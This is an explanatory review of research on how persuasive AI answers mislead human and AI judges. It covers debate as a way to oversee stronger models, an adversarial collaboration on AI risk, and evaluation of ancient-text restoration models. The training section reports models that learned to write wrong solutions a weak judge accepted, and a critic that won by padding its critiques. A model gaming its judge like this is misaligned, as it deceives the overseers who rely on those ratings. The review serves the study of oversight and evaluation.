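- Telling the models to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be persuasive. With this strategy, 62% of the claims made by the newer GPT-4o were accurate, against 78% with the others.

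The amount of information seems to connect these results. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The conditions the researchers identified as most persuasive produced 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate. The average conversation had fewer than 6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

The false claims themselves probably weren't what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no clear link with persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. People seem to have responded to detail, and models that gave more detail got more of it wrong. Inaccuracy therefore seems to be a side effect, but a rater who rewards detail would still get more false claims.

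More persuasive models are not always less accurate. Among models with identical later training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Training open models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasion about the same. The results also measure changes in opinion, not approval of wrong answers. Many of the positions depended partly on values, and the fact-checker assessed only the claims made in support of them.

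### When true answers have an advantage

If people could usually tell a good argument from a bad one, arguing for the truth would be easier than arguing for a falsehood. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026). Participants answered 30 tricky questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and got about half of them right in the first three experiments. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, and could change their minds after each discussion.

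In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, an adviser that had been right four times persuaded 95% of them, and one that had been wrong four times still persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, participants never learned the correct answers, and the consistently right adviser persuaded 90% of them while the consistently wrong one persuaded 89%.

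Participants felt least sure about those fifth questions, so the third experiment used a harder test. The adviser now argued against the correct answer that each participant was most confident in, with confidence averaging 95%. With feedback, the adviser succeeded 67% of the time if it had been right before and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the adviser that had been wrong every time succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that had been right, but this difference could be due to chance.

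True answers had some advantage. In the first conversations of the first two experiments combined, before the adviser had a track record, arguments against a participant's answer succeeded 84% of the time when the adviser's answer was true and 57% when it was false. In the fourth experiment, language models succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Human advisers succeeded 65% and 33% of the time, so the models' advantage over people was larger for false answers than for true ones.

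The advantage of true answers seems to depend on what the listener already knows. Participants were more than 90% confident, on average, about the questions they discussed first. On the fifth question in the first two experiments, their confidence was only a little over 20%, and true answers had no advantage. In the first experiment, false answers did slightly better, at 82% against 76%. Someone with firm views about a physics problem, even mistaken ones, probably has some knowledge to test an argument against.

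Discussion also gave true answers an advantage. In the third experiment's early questions without feedback, conversations persuaded people of true answers 81% of the time and false ones 48%. When participants saw only a one-line hint giving the adviser's answer, they were persuaded of true answers 25% of the time and false ones 32%. Talking gave people a chance to find a weakness in a false argument, though it also made false answers more persuasive than a hint did.

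Jones and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, feedback may come late or never, as with historical questions. A historian who spends ten years asking an AI system about lost texts may end up in the same position as the participants in the second experiment. One difference is that the study's advisers were told to defend assigned answers, and an ordinary assistant that is wrong may not argue as hard.

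### AI judges and plausible explanations

AI judges don't tire or run out of time, but a good explanation can sway them too. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 14 models that can read text and images. Each judge saw an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, with a question and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was right. The researchers varied only the explanation that came with the answer.

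Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. With a plain justification they rejected 29.7%, and with step-by-step reasoning 28.6%. Arguments that used 41 persuasion techniques had about the same effect as the plain justification (29.9%). Even when a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted the same answer 36–39% of the time when a plausible explanation was added.

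The judges also became less likely to reject right answers. Their rejection rate for these fell from 23.3% to about 12%. An explanation could have made the judges worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or simply more willing to say yes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgments, can separate the two. It assumes that a judge forms an impression of how good an answer looks and accepts the answer if the impression is above some threshold. If R is the share of right answers accepted and W the share of wrong ones, then

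discrimination: d′ = z(R) − z(W)

threshold: c = −½ [z(R) + z(W)]

Here z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher d′ means the judge separates right answers from wrong ones better, and a lower c means it accepts answers more readily.

Polish makes the raters in the opening example only slightly worse at telling true answers from false ones, with d′ falling from 0.52 for plain answers to 0.44 for polished ones. It lowers their threshold much more, from 0.26 to −1.06. Similarly, Cai and colleagues found that plausible explanations lowered the judges' thresholds by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, with no clear change in discrimination.

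The judges responded to text that supported the answer in front of them, whether or not it matched the image, rather than to extra text alone. Explanations with no specific content made them slightly stricter, and explanations taken from a different question made them much stricter. The effect of supporting explanations was largest in open models, but two of the six proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when explanations came with them.

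A lower threshold for accepting answers does little harm if the evaluator is only ranking answers that all have explanations, because it makes all of them more likely to be accepted. It does more harm when some answers lack explanations, or when the evaluator reports the share of answers that passed. The judges' overall accuracy can hide the problem. It fell by less than 2 points because the judges also accepted more right answers, which almost made up for the extra wrong ones.

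That depended on the mix of answers, which was 84 right and 96 wrong. If only 10% of the answers had been right, as in the earlier example of restorations, the same average rejection rates would give an accuracy of 46% without explanations and 35% with plain ones. Wrong proposals probably outnumber right ones in much speculative work, so the lower threshold would reduce accuracy far more there.

Telling judges to be conservative increased their rejection of wrong answers by about a quarter, and telling them to answer the question themselves first increased it by 13%, though both effects differed between models. Answering first helps much less if the judge can't work out the answer. Evaluators can also correct for false approvals, but they need questions with known answers to estimate how many there are.

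### Measuring persuasion without right answers

Competent experts disagree on many legal questions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had AI models take the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. AI judges grading the answers often gave different marks from the official examining committee.

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (April 2026), Suttle and Lillis wanted to measure how far arguments sway AI judges when there is no agreed answer. They used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, taking the dissent as a sign that the question was hard.

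Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments between them, covering both sides of every case. In each trial, an AI judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates, and chose a winner. Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to the sides at random. An advocate therefore had the stronger side about as often as the weaker one, and if the judge paid no attention to the quality of the arguments, each advocate would win about half of the time. For two advocates who meet in n trials and win m₁ and m₂ of them, they define

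persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Persuadability is the distance between the better advocate's win rate and 50%. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, persuadability is 0.75 − 0.5, or 0.25. It ranges from 0, when the advocates win equally often, to 0.5, when the same advocate always wins.

All 20 AI judges tested were persuadable to some degree. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the better advocate typically won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. For each judge's most unequal pair, that rate ranged from 63% to over 90%.

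Suttle and Lillis acknowledge that a low score is hard to interpret. The judge may have reached its own verdict and kept to it, or it may be choosing almost at random because it can't tell which argument is better. They ran two more tests to find out. In one, they swapped the order of the parties. In the other, they asked the judge for a verdict without any arguments, then showed it only an argument for the opposite side.

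| AI judge | Persuadability | Verdict changed when the order changed | Verdict changed after one opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.11 | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 58% | 82% |

The two models have nearly the same persuadability, but GPT-5.1's verdicts mostly stayed the same, while GPT-5-nano's changed with the order of the arguments and with whatever it had just read. The first column alone might suggest that the weaker model is the more independent judge.

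A high score isn't necessarily bad, because the better advocates may have made better legal points, and a good argument should sometimes change the verdict. Suttle and Lillis tested this by giving some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. In each of eight contests between two copies of the same advocate, the copy with the summary won more often, though by a small margin. Legal content therefore had some influence, but it is unclear how much of the rest came from style.

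The method shows how much a verdict depends on who argued for it, but not whether the verdict is right. Evaluators could apply it to an ancient text by having two AI systems argue for rival restorations, randomly assigning which system defends which reading. If one system won 80% of the time whatever it defended, the ratings would reflect skill at arguing much more than the merits of the readings. The design doesn't test whether hearing both sides brings judges closer to the truth.

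### Does the gap grow when nobody knows the answer?

Apart from the legal study, these experiments compared people's judgments, or the claims they heard, with verifiable facts. Applying the results to lost texts and distant forecasts assumes that raters would behave similarly when judging these.

There is good reason to expect ratings to reward persuasive answers over accurate ones. Raters who haven't seen an answer key are in the same position whether or not one exists. Their judgments depend on the evidence they have and how long they can spend on it. A reader with three minutes for a 5,000-token passage may be in no better a position, and possibly a worse one, than an epigrapher studying a gap in an inscription.

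But people rating unanswerable questions will often have less evidence than the participants in these studies, which is a reason to expect a larger effect. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, true answers lost their advantage on the questions that participants felt least sure about. Cai and colleagues found a similar difference among AI judges. Persuasive explanations made the judges reject wrong answers less often, by about 7 points on easy questions, which they could answer 93% of the time, and by 12.5 points on the main set. (The wrong answers to the easy questions were deliberately made up, so the comparison isn't exact.) Training would make the problem worse if neither the model nor its raters could find the facts, and developers would have no answer key to help them notice.

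The prediction also depends on what "larger" means. Suppose the raters in the opening example lost all ability to tell true from false and approved 85% of polished answers and 40% of plain ones. Training would raise approval from 62.5% to 85%, as before. The false approval rate would rise by 22.5 points instead of 25 because it started higher, but it would end at 85% instead of 80%. Training would appear to do slightly less harm because approved answers were already no more likely to be true than rejected ones, and that would still be the case after training.

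Persuasion may also be less of a problem in some of these cases. Many restorations are a few words long and many forecasts are a single number, which leaves little room for rhetoric. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, bare hints succeeded 17% of the time on the final question, compared with 42% for conversations. Specialists may spend weeks on a reading instead of three minutes, and they may be warier if they know that nobody can confirm it. Developers can also avoid rewarding approval by training restoration models on hidden parts of surviving texts, or forecasting models on questions that have already resolved. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the models' wrong answers were much less misleading.

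Ratings are likely to favour persuasive answers most when an AI system writes long explanations, has learned from approval, and is rated by people who know little relevant to the question. A speculative theory in a new field or a detailed scenario for 2060 can easily meet all three conditions. A ranked list of three-word restorations, from a model that learned by filling gaps in surviving texts, meets at most the third. Researchers could test the effect of raters' knowledge by grouping questions with known answers according to how much the raters know about them, then checking whether the ratings advantage of true answers shrinks towards zero as raters know less.

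## Does having AI systems argue opposite sides help the judge?

Suttle and Lillis's legal study left open whether hearing both sides brings a judge closer to the truth. Other researchers have tested this on questions with known answers, using a method called debate that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The judge can be a person or a weaker model.

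A debater defending a false answer needs claims that fit together and survive attack, while the opponent needs to show the judge only one flaw. If false claims usually lose, a system trained to win debates should learn not to make them. This argument assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) put it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. That is true only if the opponent can find the flaw and the judge can recognise it. A dishonest debater might still win by confusing the judge or dragging out the argument.

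### Debates about a hidden text

Michael and colleagues tested the idea with people as both debaters and judges, most of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story that the judge had not. One debater defended the right answer to a question about the story, and the other a wrong one. Both could show the judge short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine.

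Judges who heard two humans argue opposite sides chose the right answer 84% of the time. When a single human adviser argued for an answer picked at random, and was therefore wrong half the time, judges were right 74% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate had no advantage over a single adviser.

The judges' mistakes suggest that more skilled debaters might make judges more accurate, while a more skilled single adviser might make them less accurate. In 46% of the mistakes in human debates, the honest debater missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater would do less often. With a single human adviser, 52% of the mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, which a better adviser would presumably do more successfully.

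Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the test with stronger AI debaters, again using stories that the judges could not read. This time debate had a clear advantage:

| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judge | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers also made the AI systems more persuasive by generating several arguments each time and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters made the AI judge more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made it less accurate. Persuasion skews ratings when only one side is persuasive, but when both debaters became more persuasive in these debates, the side with the right answer benefited more.

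AI judges became less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, because lying for the wrong answer was easier. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

### When the judge can see everything

Debaters in these experiments could help the judge simply by passing on parts of the story. To separate that effect from the value of the arguments, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) compared nine tasks. In three of them, the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

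Debate beat the randomly assigned adviser on every task, though the researchers note that an adviser who is wrong half of the time is easy to beat. When a text was hidden from the judge, debate also made all but the weakest judge more accurate than they were without help, but letting the judge read the text worked better. When nothing was hidden, debate gave little or no benefit over letting the judge answer alone. On the text-only tasks of this kind, it reduced the accuracy of the weakest judge and of a judge that was the same model as the debaters. Much of the benefit on the hidden-text tasks therefore probably came from the extra information the judge received.

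An ordinary AI assistant argues for the answer it would choose itself, rather than one assigned at random. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues studied advisers that did this, judges found them equally convincing whether they were right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, judges noticed wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected more of the right ones.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and made no difference in the other two. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions.

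In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one unsuccessful pairing, adding a critic seems to have made the judge do less checking of its own. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, the judge had done its own checking in 67–82% when it heard only from the solver, but in 16–31% when there was a critic. Almost all of the benefit in the successful pairings came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals added no measurable benefit.

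Two of the same researchers had earlier found that debate did worse than a single adviser in 11 of 16 conditions (Elasky and Nakasako, 2026, *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight*). Judges tended to accept a plausible argument when both debaters were wrong, and reading the debate made this worse. A later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and concludes that debate helps only if the judge is capable enough.

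### Results with human judges

People may benefit from debate more than AI judges do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 points.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked participants about little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). About half of the participants started with a mistaken general belief about their topic. Participants in the debate group chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their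 accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group with a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

People who had read a debate did only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but that of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that most of the AI judges already knew the relevant facts from training, so debate had little to add.

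### Training with a critic

Debate could also change what models learn when their reward comes from a judge they can fool. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

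With a critic added, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability is probably the more important benefit, because without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

But the critic could learn to fool the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left some objections poorly explained.

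### When neither side has the answer

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the correct answers, and the debaters could usually cite concrete evidence, such as a passage in the story or an input that made a program fail. In most of them, one side was guaranteed to be right. In a debate about the Cyprus inscription, both sides could be wrong, since the lost phrase might be neither "in year" nor "from their own means".

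Let s be the chance that one of the two proposed answers is right. If one is, let e be the chance that the debate turns up evidence that settles the matter. Suppose the judge picks the right answer when that happens, and otherwise picks whichever side sounds better, which is right half of the time. Then

accuracy = s × [e + (1 − e)/2] = s(1 + e)/2

In the hidden-story experiments s was 1, so an accuracy of 88% would correspond to an e of 0.76. If s is 0.3 and e is 0.1, accuracy is only 16.5%, and even perfect evidence could not raise it above 30%. The judge would still declare a winner every time. Real judges may do better because they have some knowledge of their own, but a debate can't select an answer that neither side proposed.

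The claim that lies are hard to defend also assumes that the debater knows they are lies. Carro, Mester and colleagues point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) that a debater who sincerely believes a false answer may defend it as well as an honest opponent defends the true one. They held debates on 145 questions without an answer key, mostly moral dilemmas, so they couldn't measure the judge's accuracy, but they could see what influenced its verdicts.

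The AI judge chose the same side in about 85% of the debates on a given question, whichever models were arguing, so its prior views probably had a large influence on its decisions. When the debaters spoke in turn, it tended to favour the second speaker. Models were also more persuasive when they defended positions they already held, which favours the truth only if their beliefs tend to be true. A model that had learned a mistaken restoration from a modern edition could be just as persuasive in defending it.

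### What a debate can still expose

A judge can recognize some errors without knowing the right answer. Suppose an AI system supports the reading "in year" by citing three inscriptions with the same wording. Its opponent can look them up and report that one doesn't exist, and the judge can confirm this in a few minutes.

A debate can also expose an invalid step in an argument. If a forecaster gives a 15% chance to a permanently crewed Mars base in 2060 and 20% to such a base that grows its own food, the opponent can point out that the second outcome requires the first, so it can't be more likely. The judge can then tell that at least one of the numbers is wrong without waiting until 2060.

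An opponent can also raise an alternative that the other side ignored. If one system argues that the newly found CRISPR-like enzyme works on the RNAs made from the nearby repeats, another can propose that it works on different RNAs or is inactive. Existing laboratory results don't rule out either alternative, which the judge can check, so the original proposal deserves less confidence than its advocate claimed.

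A conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is bad. The text on the Cyprus stone may well have been "in year" even if the system defending that reading invented a citation. Equally, an answer that survives a debate has been tested only against the objections that one opponent found and one judge understood. If the debaters are copies of the same model, as in several of these experiments, they may have the same gaps in knowledge and overlook the same mistake. When nobody has decisive evidence, an evaluator would probably learn more from a list of the objections the judge confirmed than from knowing which side won.

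### A human case: disagreement about AI risk

People have tried something similar on the question of how much danger AI poses to humanity, which no one can yet answer. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) reports an adversarial collaboration on this question, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would settle the matter.

The fuller report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes 22 participants in two groups. The "concerned" group, all specialists in relevant fields, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The "skeptical" group, mostly people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, put it at 0.12%. Specialists and skilled forecasters had been similarly divided in a separate forecasting tournament on existential risks.

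The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, gives an example of a useless question. If someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 3% and would still put it at 3% after a cyberattack that killed or injured at least a hundred people, then asking whether such an attack will happen doesn't help them estimate the risk.

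Suppose instead that this person sees a 15% chance of such an attack and would raise their estimate from 3% to 10% if it happened. To be consistent, they should lower it to about 1.8% if it didn't, because 0.15 × 10% + 0.85 × 1.8% is about 3%. Their estimate would then move by about 2 points on average, so the question would be worth tracking.

Neither group moved substantially towards the other, according to the institute's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. One of the best questions the participants found was whether independent evaluators would report, before 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Their forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about 1 point out of 20.

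Most of the disagreement was therefore not about the events before 2030 that they examined. Part of it concerned how soon the harm would come and what counted as a catastrophe. When asked about a broader range of severe harms over the next thousand years, including very low well-being, the skeptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. The groups also differed in general outlook. The skeptics tended to expect slow change and to want strong evidence for an unprecedented disaster, while the concerned group found it less surprising that systems more capable than people might displace them.

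Defenders of such exercises can reply that narrowing a dispute is useful even if nobody changes their mind. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, observe that many scientific disputes go unresolved, and that adversarial collaboration gets opponents to design decisive tests together. The AI-risk participants began with two numbers that nobody could check before 2100. They ended with questions that can be scored in 2030 and a good idea of how little the answers would settle. That is useful to anyone planning to wait for those answers before acting on AI risk, because the two sides will probably still disagree.

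Agreeing on a question is also difficult. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that one criterion in a question about AI capabilities was much harder to meet than the others, so two people could agree on the wording and still expect different things to count. Evaluators could ask AI debaters for the same kind of list by having each side name the observation that would most change its estimate. For the enzyme, that might be a laboratory test of whether it is active at all.

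## How can a reconstruction of the past be tested?

Nobody can show a rater or a debater the lost phrase on the Cyprus stone, but a great deal of ancient text has survived, and researchers can test a model by hiding parts of it. They set aside a group of documents before training, then hide a legible stretch of one. Given the rest of the document, the model produces a ranked list of restorations, which the researchers compare with the hidden letters. Repeating this over thousands of gaps produces a score based on known text instead of opinion.

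Top-1 accuracy is the share of gaps for which the first suggestion is exactly right, and top-20 accuracy is the share for which the right text appears among the first 20. The character error rate is the number of letters one would have to insert, delete or change to turn the first suggestion into the hidden text, divided by the length of the hidden text. *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models* (Zhang, Caraffa and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a medieval Latin contract, in which the parties make a promise for themselves and "our heirs", *nostrisque heredibus*. When the letters *heredi* were hidden, one model proposed *fratri*, which changes "heirs" to "brothers". As a first suggestion, this would have a character error rate of 5/6, or 83%, although the sentence still makes sense.

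### Three generations of restoration models

In 2022, Assael and colleagues published Ithaca, a model trained on a collection of 78,608 Greek inscriptions. To test it, they held back the inscriptions whose catalogue number ended in 3 and hid one to ten letters at a time. Ithaca's first guess was correct 61.8% of the time, and the correct answer was among its top 20 guesses 78.3% of the time. Its character error rate was 26.3%.

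Two graduate students with seven years of relevant training tried the same task. They could search the training texts for similar passages, and got 25.3% of the gaps right. When they also had Ithaca's 20 suggestions, they got 71.7% right, more than either the students or the model got alone. If the right text was on their lists as often as in the whole test, and they always chose from the list, they picked it about nine times in ten when it was there. Ithaca ranked it first in about eight in ten of those cases. Assael and colleagues note that the students were not yet equal to established specialists, so the experiment doesn't show that the model beats the best epigraphers.

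Aeneas, its successor for Latin, learned from more than 176,000 inscriptions. Google DeepMind reports that for gaps of up to ten letters, the correct text was among the model's top 20 predictions 73% of the time. In its study, 23 historians worked on 60 inscriptions from the test set, first alone and then with help from Aeneas. They did best when they had both the model's predictions and its list of similar inscriptions. They also became more confident and found the results useful as starting points for research. In The Debrief, Whalen quotes the critic Jason Colavito, who points out that a useful starting point need not be accurate.

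Apollo Restore, the 2026 model by McGovern and colleagues, learned from about 600 million words of Greek. Its results show how much a score depends on the choice of gaps. About 69% of the gaps in the test data are only one to three letters long, and specialists can usually fill those without help. McGovern and colleagues therefore also averaged the results so that every length from 1 to 20 letters counted equally:

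| Type of text | Top-20, gaps of 1–10 letters, unweighted | Top-20, lengths 1–20 weighted equally | Top-1, lengths 1–20 weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday papyri (letters, receipts, contracts) | 80.6% | 63.2% | 43.2% |
| Literary papyri | 54.6% | 32.7% | 17.5% |
| Inscriptions | 61.0% | 39.3% | 24.8% |

Specialists also restored real damaged texts against the clock, half of them with Apollo and half without. Apollo saved an average of 1.3 minutes per text, but it made them faster on only 11 of the 20 texts. It seems to have helped more with restorations that people overlooked. One tax receipt is signed by a man called Germanos, whose name is missing from an earlier line. Both specialists who had Apollo restored the name, but only one of the four without it did. Because these gaps were real, success meant finding the restoration that editors had already published.

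### How hidden gaps differ from real ones

To test a model, researchers usually hide random parts of the surviving text. Real damage tends to fall on edges and corners, and some of it was deliberate, as when Romans chiselled a disgraced emperor's name off a monument. Editors have also already filled many of the easy gaps, so the ones that remain are harder than average.

The 1,184 notaries' records from medieval Bologna that Zhang and colleagues used show this selection. Specialists had confidently filled about half of the damaged places. The median length of those gaps was 6 letters, compared with 9 for the gaps they could measure but not fill. The wording mattered too. After further training on these records, Aeneas had a top-1 accuracy of 68% in the opening formulas, which vary little between documents, and 41% in the notaries' summary notes, which are full of names and particulars.

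Suppose that 80% of the gaps in a test come from opening formulas and 20% from summary notes. At those rates the model would score 63%. If an archive's unsolved gaps had the opposite mix, the same model would fill only 46% of them correctly.

Most tests also give the model the exact number of missing letters. An editor can sometimes work out that number on a stone with regularly spaced lettering, but not where the stone has broken off. McGovern and colleagues note that a scribe writing quickly on papyrus could squeeze ten letters into a space that looks big enough for four. When Google DeepMind withheld the length, the top-20 accuracy of Aeneas fell from 73% to 58%. On the Bologna records, its top-1 accuracy fell from 72% to 42% for gaps of up to seven letters, and from 29% to 6% for longer ones. Apollo learned to work with missing or wrong lengths, and its accuracy fell less. On everyday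 papyri, its balanced top-1 accuracy was 43% with the right length, 36% with a wrong one, and 33% without one.

Another danger is leakage, in which test answers, or hints of them, appear in what a model was trained on or can look up. Scholars published most ancient texts long ago, and a general-purpose language model may have been trained on all of them. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by using records that had never been public. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland (2026), in *Stoicheia*, trained ten versions of a model for Greek, leaving a different part of the literature out of each, so every passage in their collection is new to at least one version. They point out that this guarantee covers only the wording, because a version's training data may still include a commentary on the passage or a paraphrase of it.

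Cullhed and Thörn Cleland also tested several models on six inscriptions that scholars edited only after the models' training data had been collected:

| Model | Top-1 on Ithaca's original test set | Top-1 on the six newly edited inscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ithaca | 63% | 48% |
| Aeneas, Greek version | 64% | 53% |
| Stoicheia | 75% | 64% |

The lower scores don't prove leakage, because the developers of all three models had also kept the original test inscriptions out of training. The two tests chose and scored their gaps differently, and six inscriptions are a small sample. Much of the drop may have occurred because the new texts were harder. Whatever the cause, a score from one collection is a poor guide to how well a model will do on a newly found inscription.

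Hiding known text also lets researchers measure how many wrong answers an expert would find plausible. A palaeographer, a specialist in old handwriting, reviewed wrong suggestions for five of the Bologna records. When the models were given the length of the gap, the palaeographer judged 13% of the wrong suggestions from Aeneas acceptable in grammar and context, and 24% of those from DeepSeek, a general-purpose model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that automatic scores understate how good the models are. That is reasonable if the aim is to give scholars ideas. But these suggestions are wrong as a record of what the notary wrote, and an expert might have kept them if the original had been lost.

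### When the answer key is an editor's guess

Evaluators often test a model on real gaps by comparing its restorations with those of modern editors. Suppose editors are right in 70 of 100 gaps, though nobody knows which 70. A model reproduces their reading in 80 gaps, and is equally likely to do so whether the reading is right or wrong. Its score is 80%, but only 56 of the 80 readings it reproduced are right (80% of 70).

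The model disagrees with the editors in the other 20 gaps. The editors were right in 14 of them, so the model is wrong there. The editors were wrong in the remaining 6, where the model may or may not have found the original word. Its real accuracy is therefore between 56% and 62%. A model that knew every original word would agree with the editors in only 70 gaps, so it would score 70% and appear worse than this one.

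The range is wider if the model's agreement depends on whether the editors are right. At worst, the model reproduces all 30 of the editors' wrong readings and only 50 of their 70 right ones. At best, it reproduces all 70 right readings and gives the correct reading in the 20 gaps where it disagrees with the editors. A score of 80% could then mean a real accuracy anywhere from 50% to 90%.

Apollo's first suggestion matched the editor's in 63% of real gaps in everyday papyri. Experts compared the two readings only where they differed, and rated Apollo's as equal or better in 36.7% of those cases. They preferred the editor's reading in 55% and Apollo's in 16%. McGovern and colleagues also report that experts judged Apollo's restorations at least as good as human ones in 77% of all cases. That figure adds the 63% where Apollo agreed with the editor to 36.7% of the remaining 37%.

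A model can also learn the editors' guesses in training. Assael and colleagues left editors' restorations in Ithaca's training texts because they needed as much text as possible. They answer the charge of circularity by saying that Ithaca offers suggestions for scholars to weigh and does not treat any restoration as certain. This is a fair defence of the tool, but Ithaca's agreement with an editor is still not independent evidence for the editor's restoration. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland argue that anything Ithaca proposes for about 80% of its collection depends partly on earlier scholars' reconstructions.

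McGovern and colleagues write that Apollo is never shown scholarly restorations in training. But they also describe filling in the existing restorations to make a clean text before hiding new stretches of it. The restored words would then be part of the context the model learned from, even if it never had to predict them.

### Evidence from outside the text

Occasionally a reconstruction can be checked because the missing words are found. In the *Res Gestae*, Augustus says that after a certain date he surpassed everyone in some quality, but the Latin word was lost from the copy at Ankara. The nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen restored it as *dignitate*, "in dignity". He had far better evidence than most restorers, since the same monument carried a Greek translation. But fragments of another copy, found at Antioch in Pisidia in the early twentieth century, showed that the word was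 *auctoritate*, "in authority" or "influence". Historians have since built much of their account of Augustus's power on that word.

Such finds are rare and unpredictable. To use them as a test, researchers would need to record a model's suggestions before the find, with a probability for each. Otherwise people will remember the suggestions that came true and forget the rest. McGovern and colleagues describe an inscription from Messene for which Apollo improved on the first edition of 1991 and matched a scholarly re-edition of 2012. The match is impressive if the model inferred the readings from context. But the 2012 edition had been in print for more than a decade, so the match is weaker evidence unless that edition's readings were absent from the training data.

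Physical examination can also settle an argument about a text. Historians long assumed that Athenian public inscriptions with an old form of the letter sigma dated from before 446 BCE. In 1990, photographic enhancement and laser scanning of one of these inscriptions confirmed that it dated from 418 BCE, 40 years later than the conventional date. Scholars then moved several others to later dates. Assael and colleagues removed the disputed decrees from the training data and used Ithaca to date them. Its estimates differed from the new dates by 5 years on average, while the old dates differed by 27. The scan is direct evidence for the later date of only one inscription. Ithaca's estimates are weaker evidence, because scholars had dated the other inscriptions it learned from, but they show that the wording fits the later dates.

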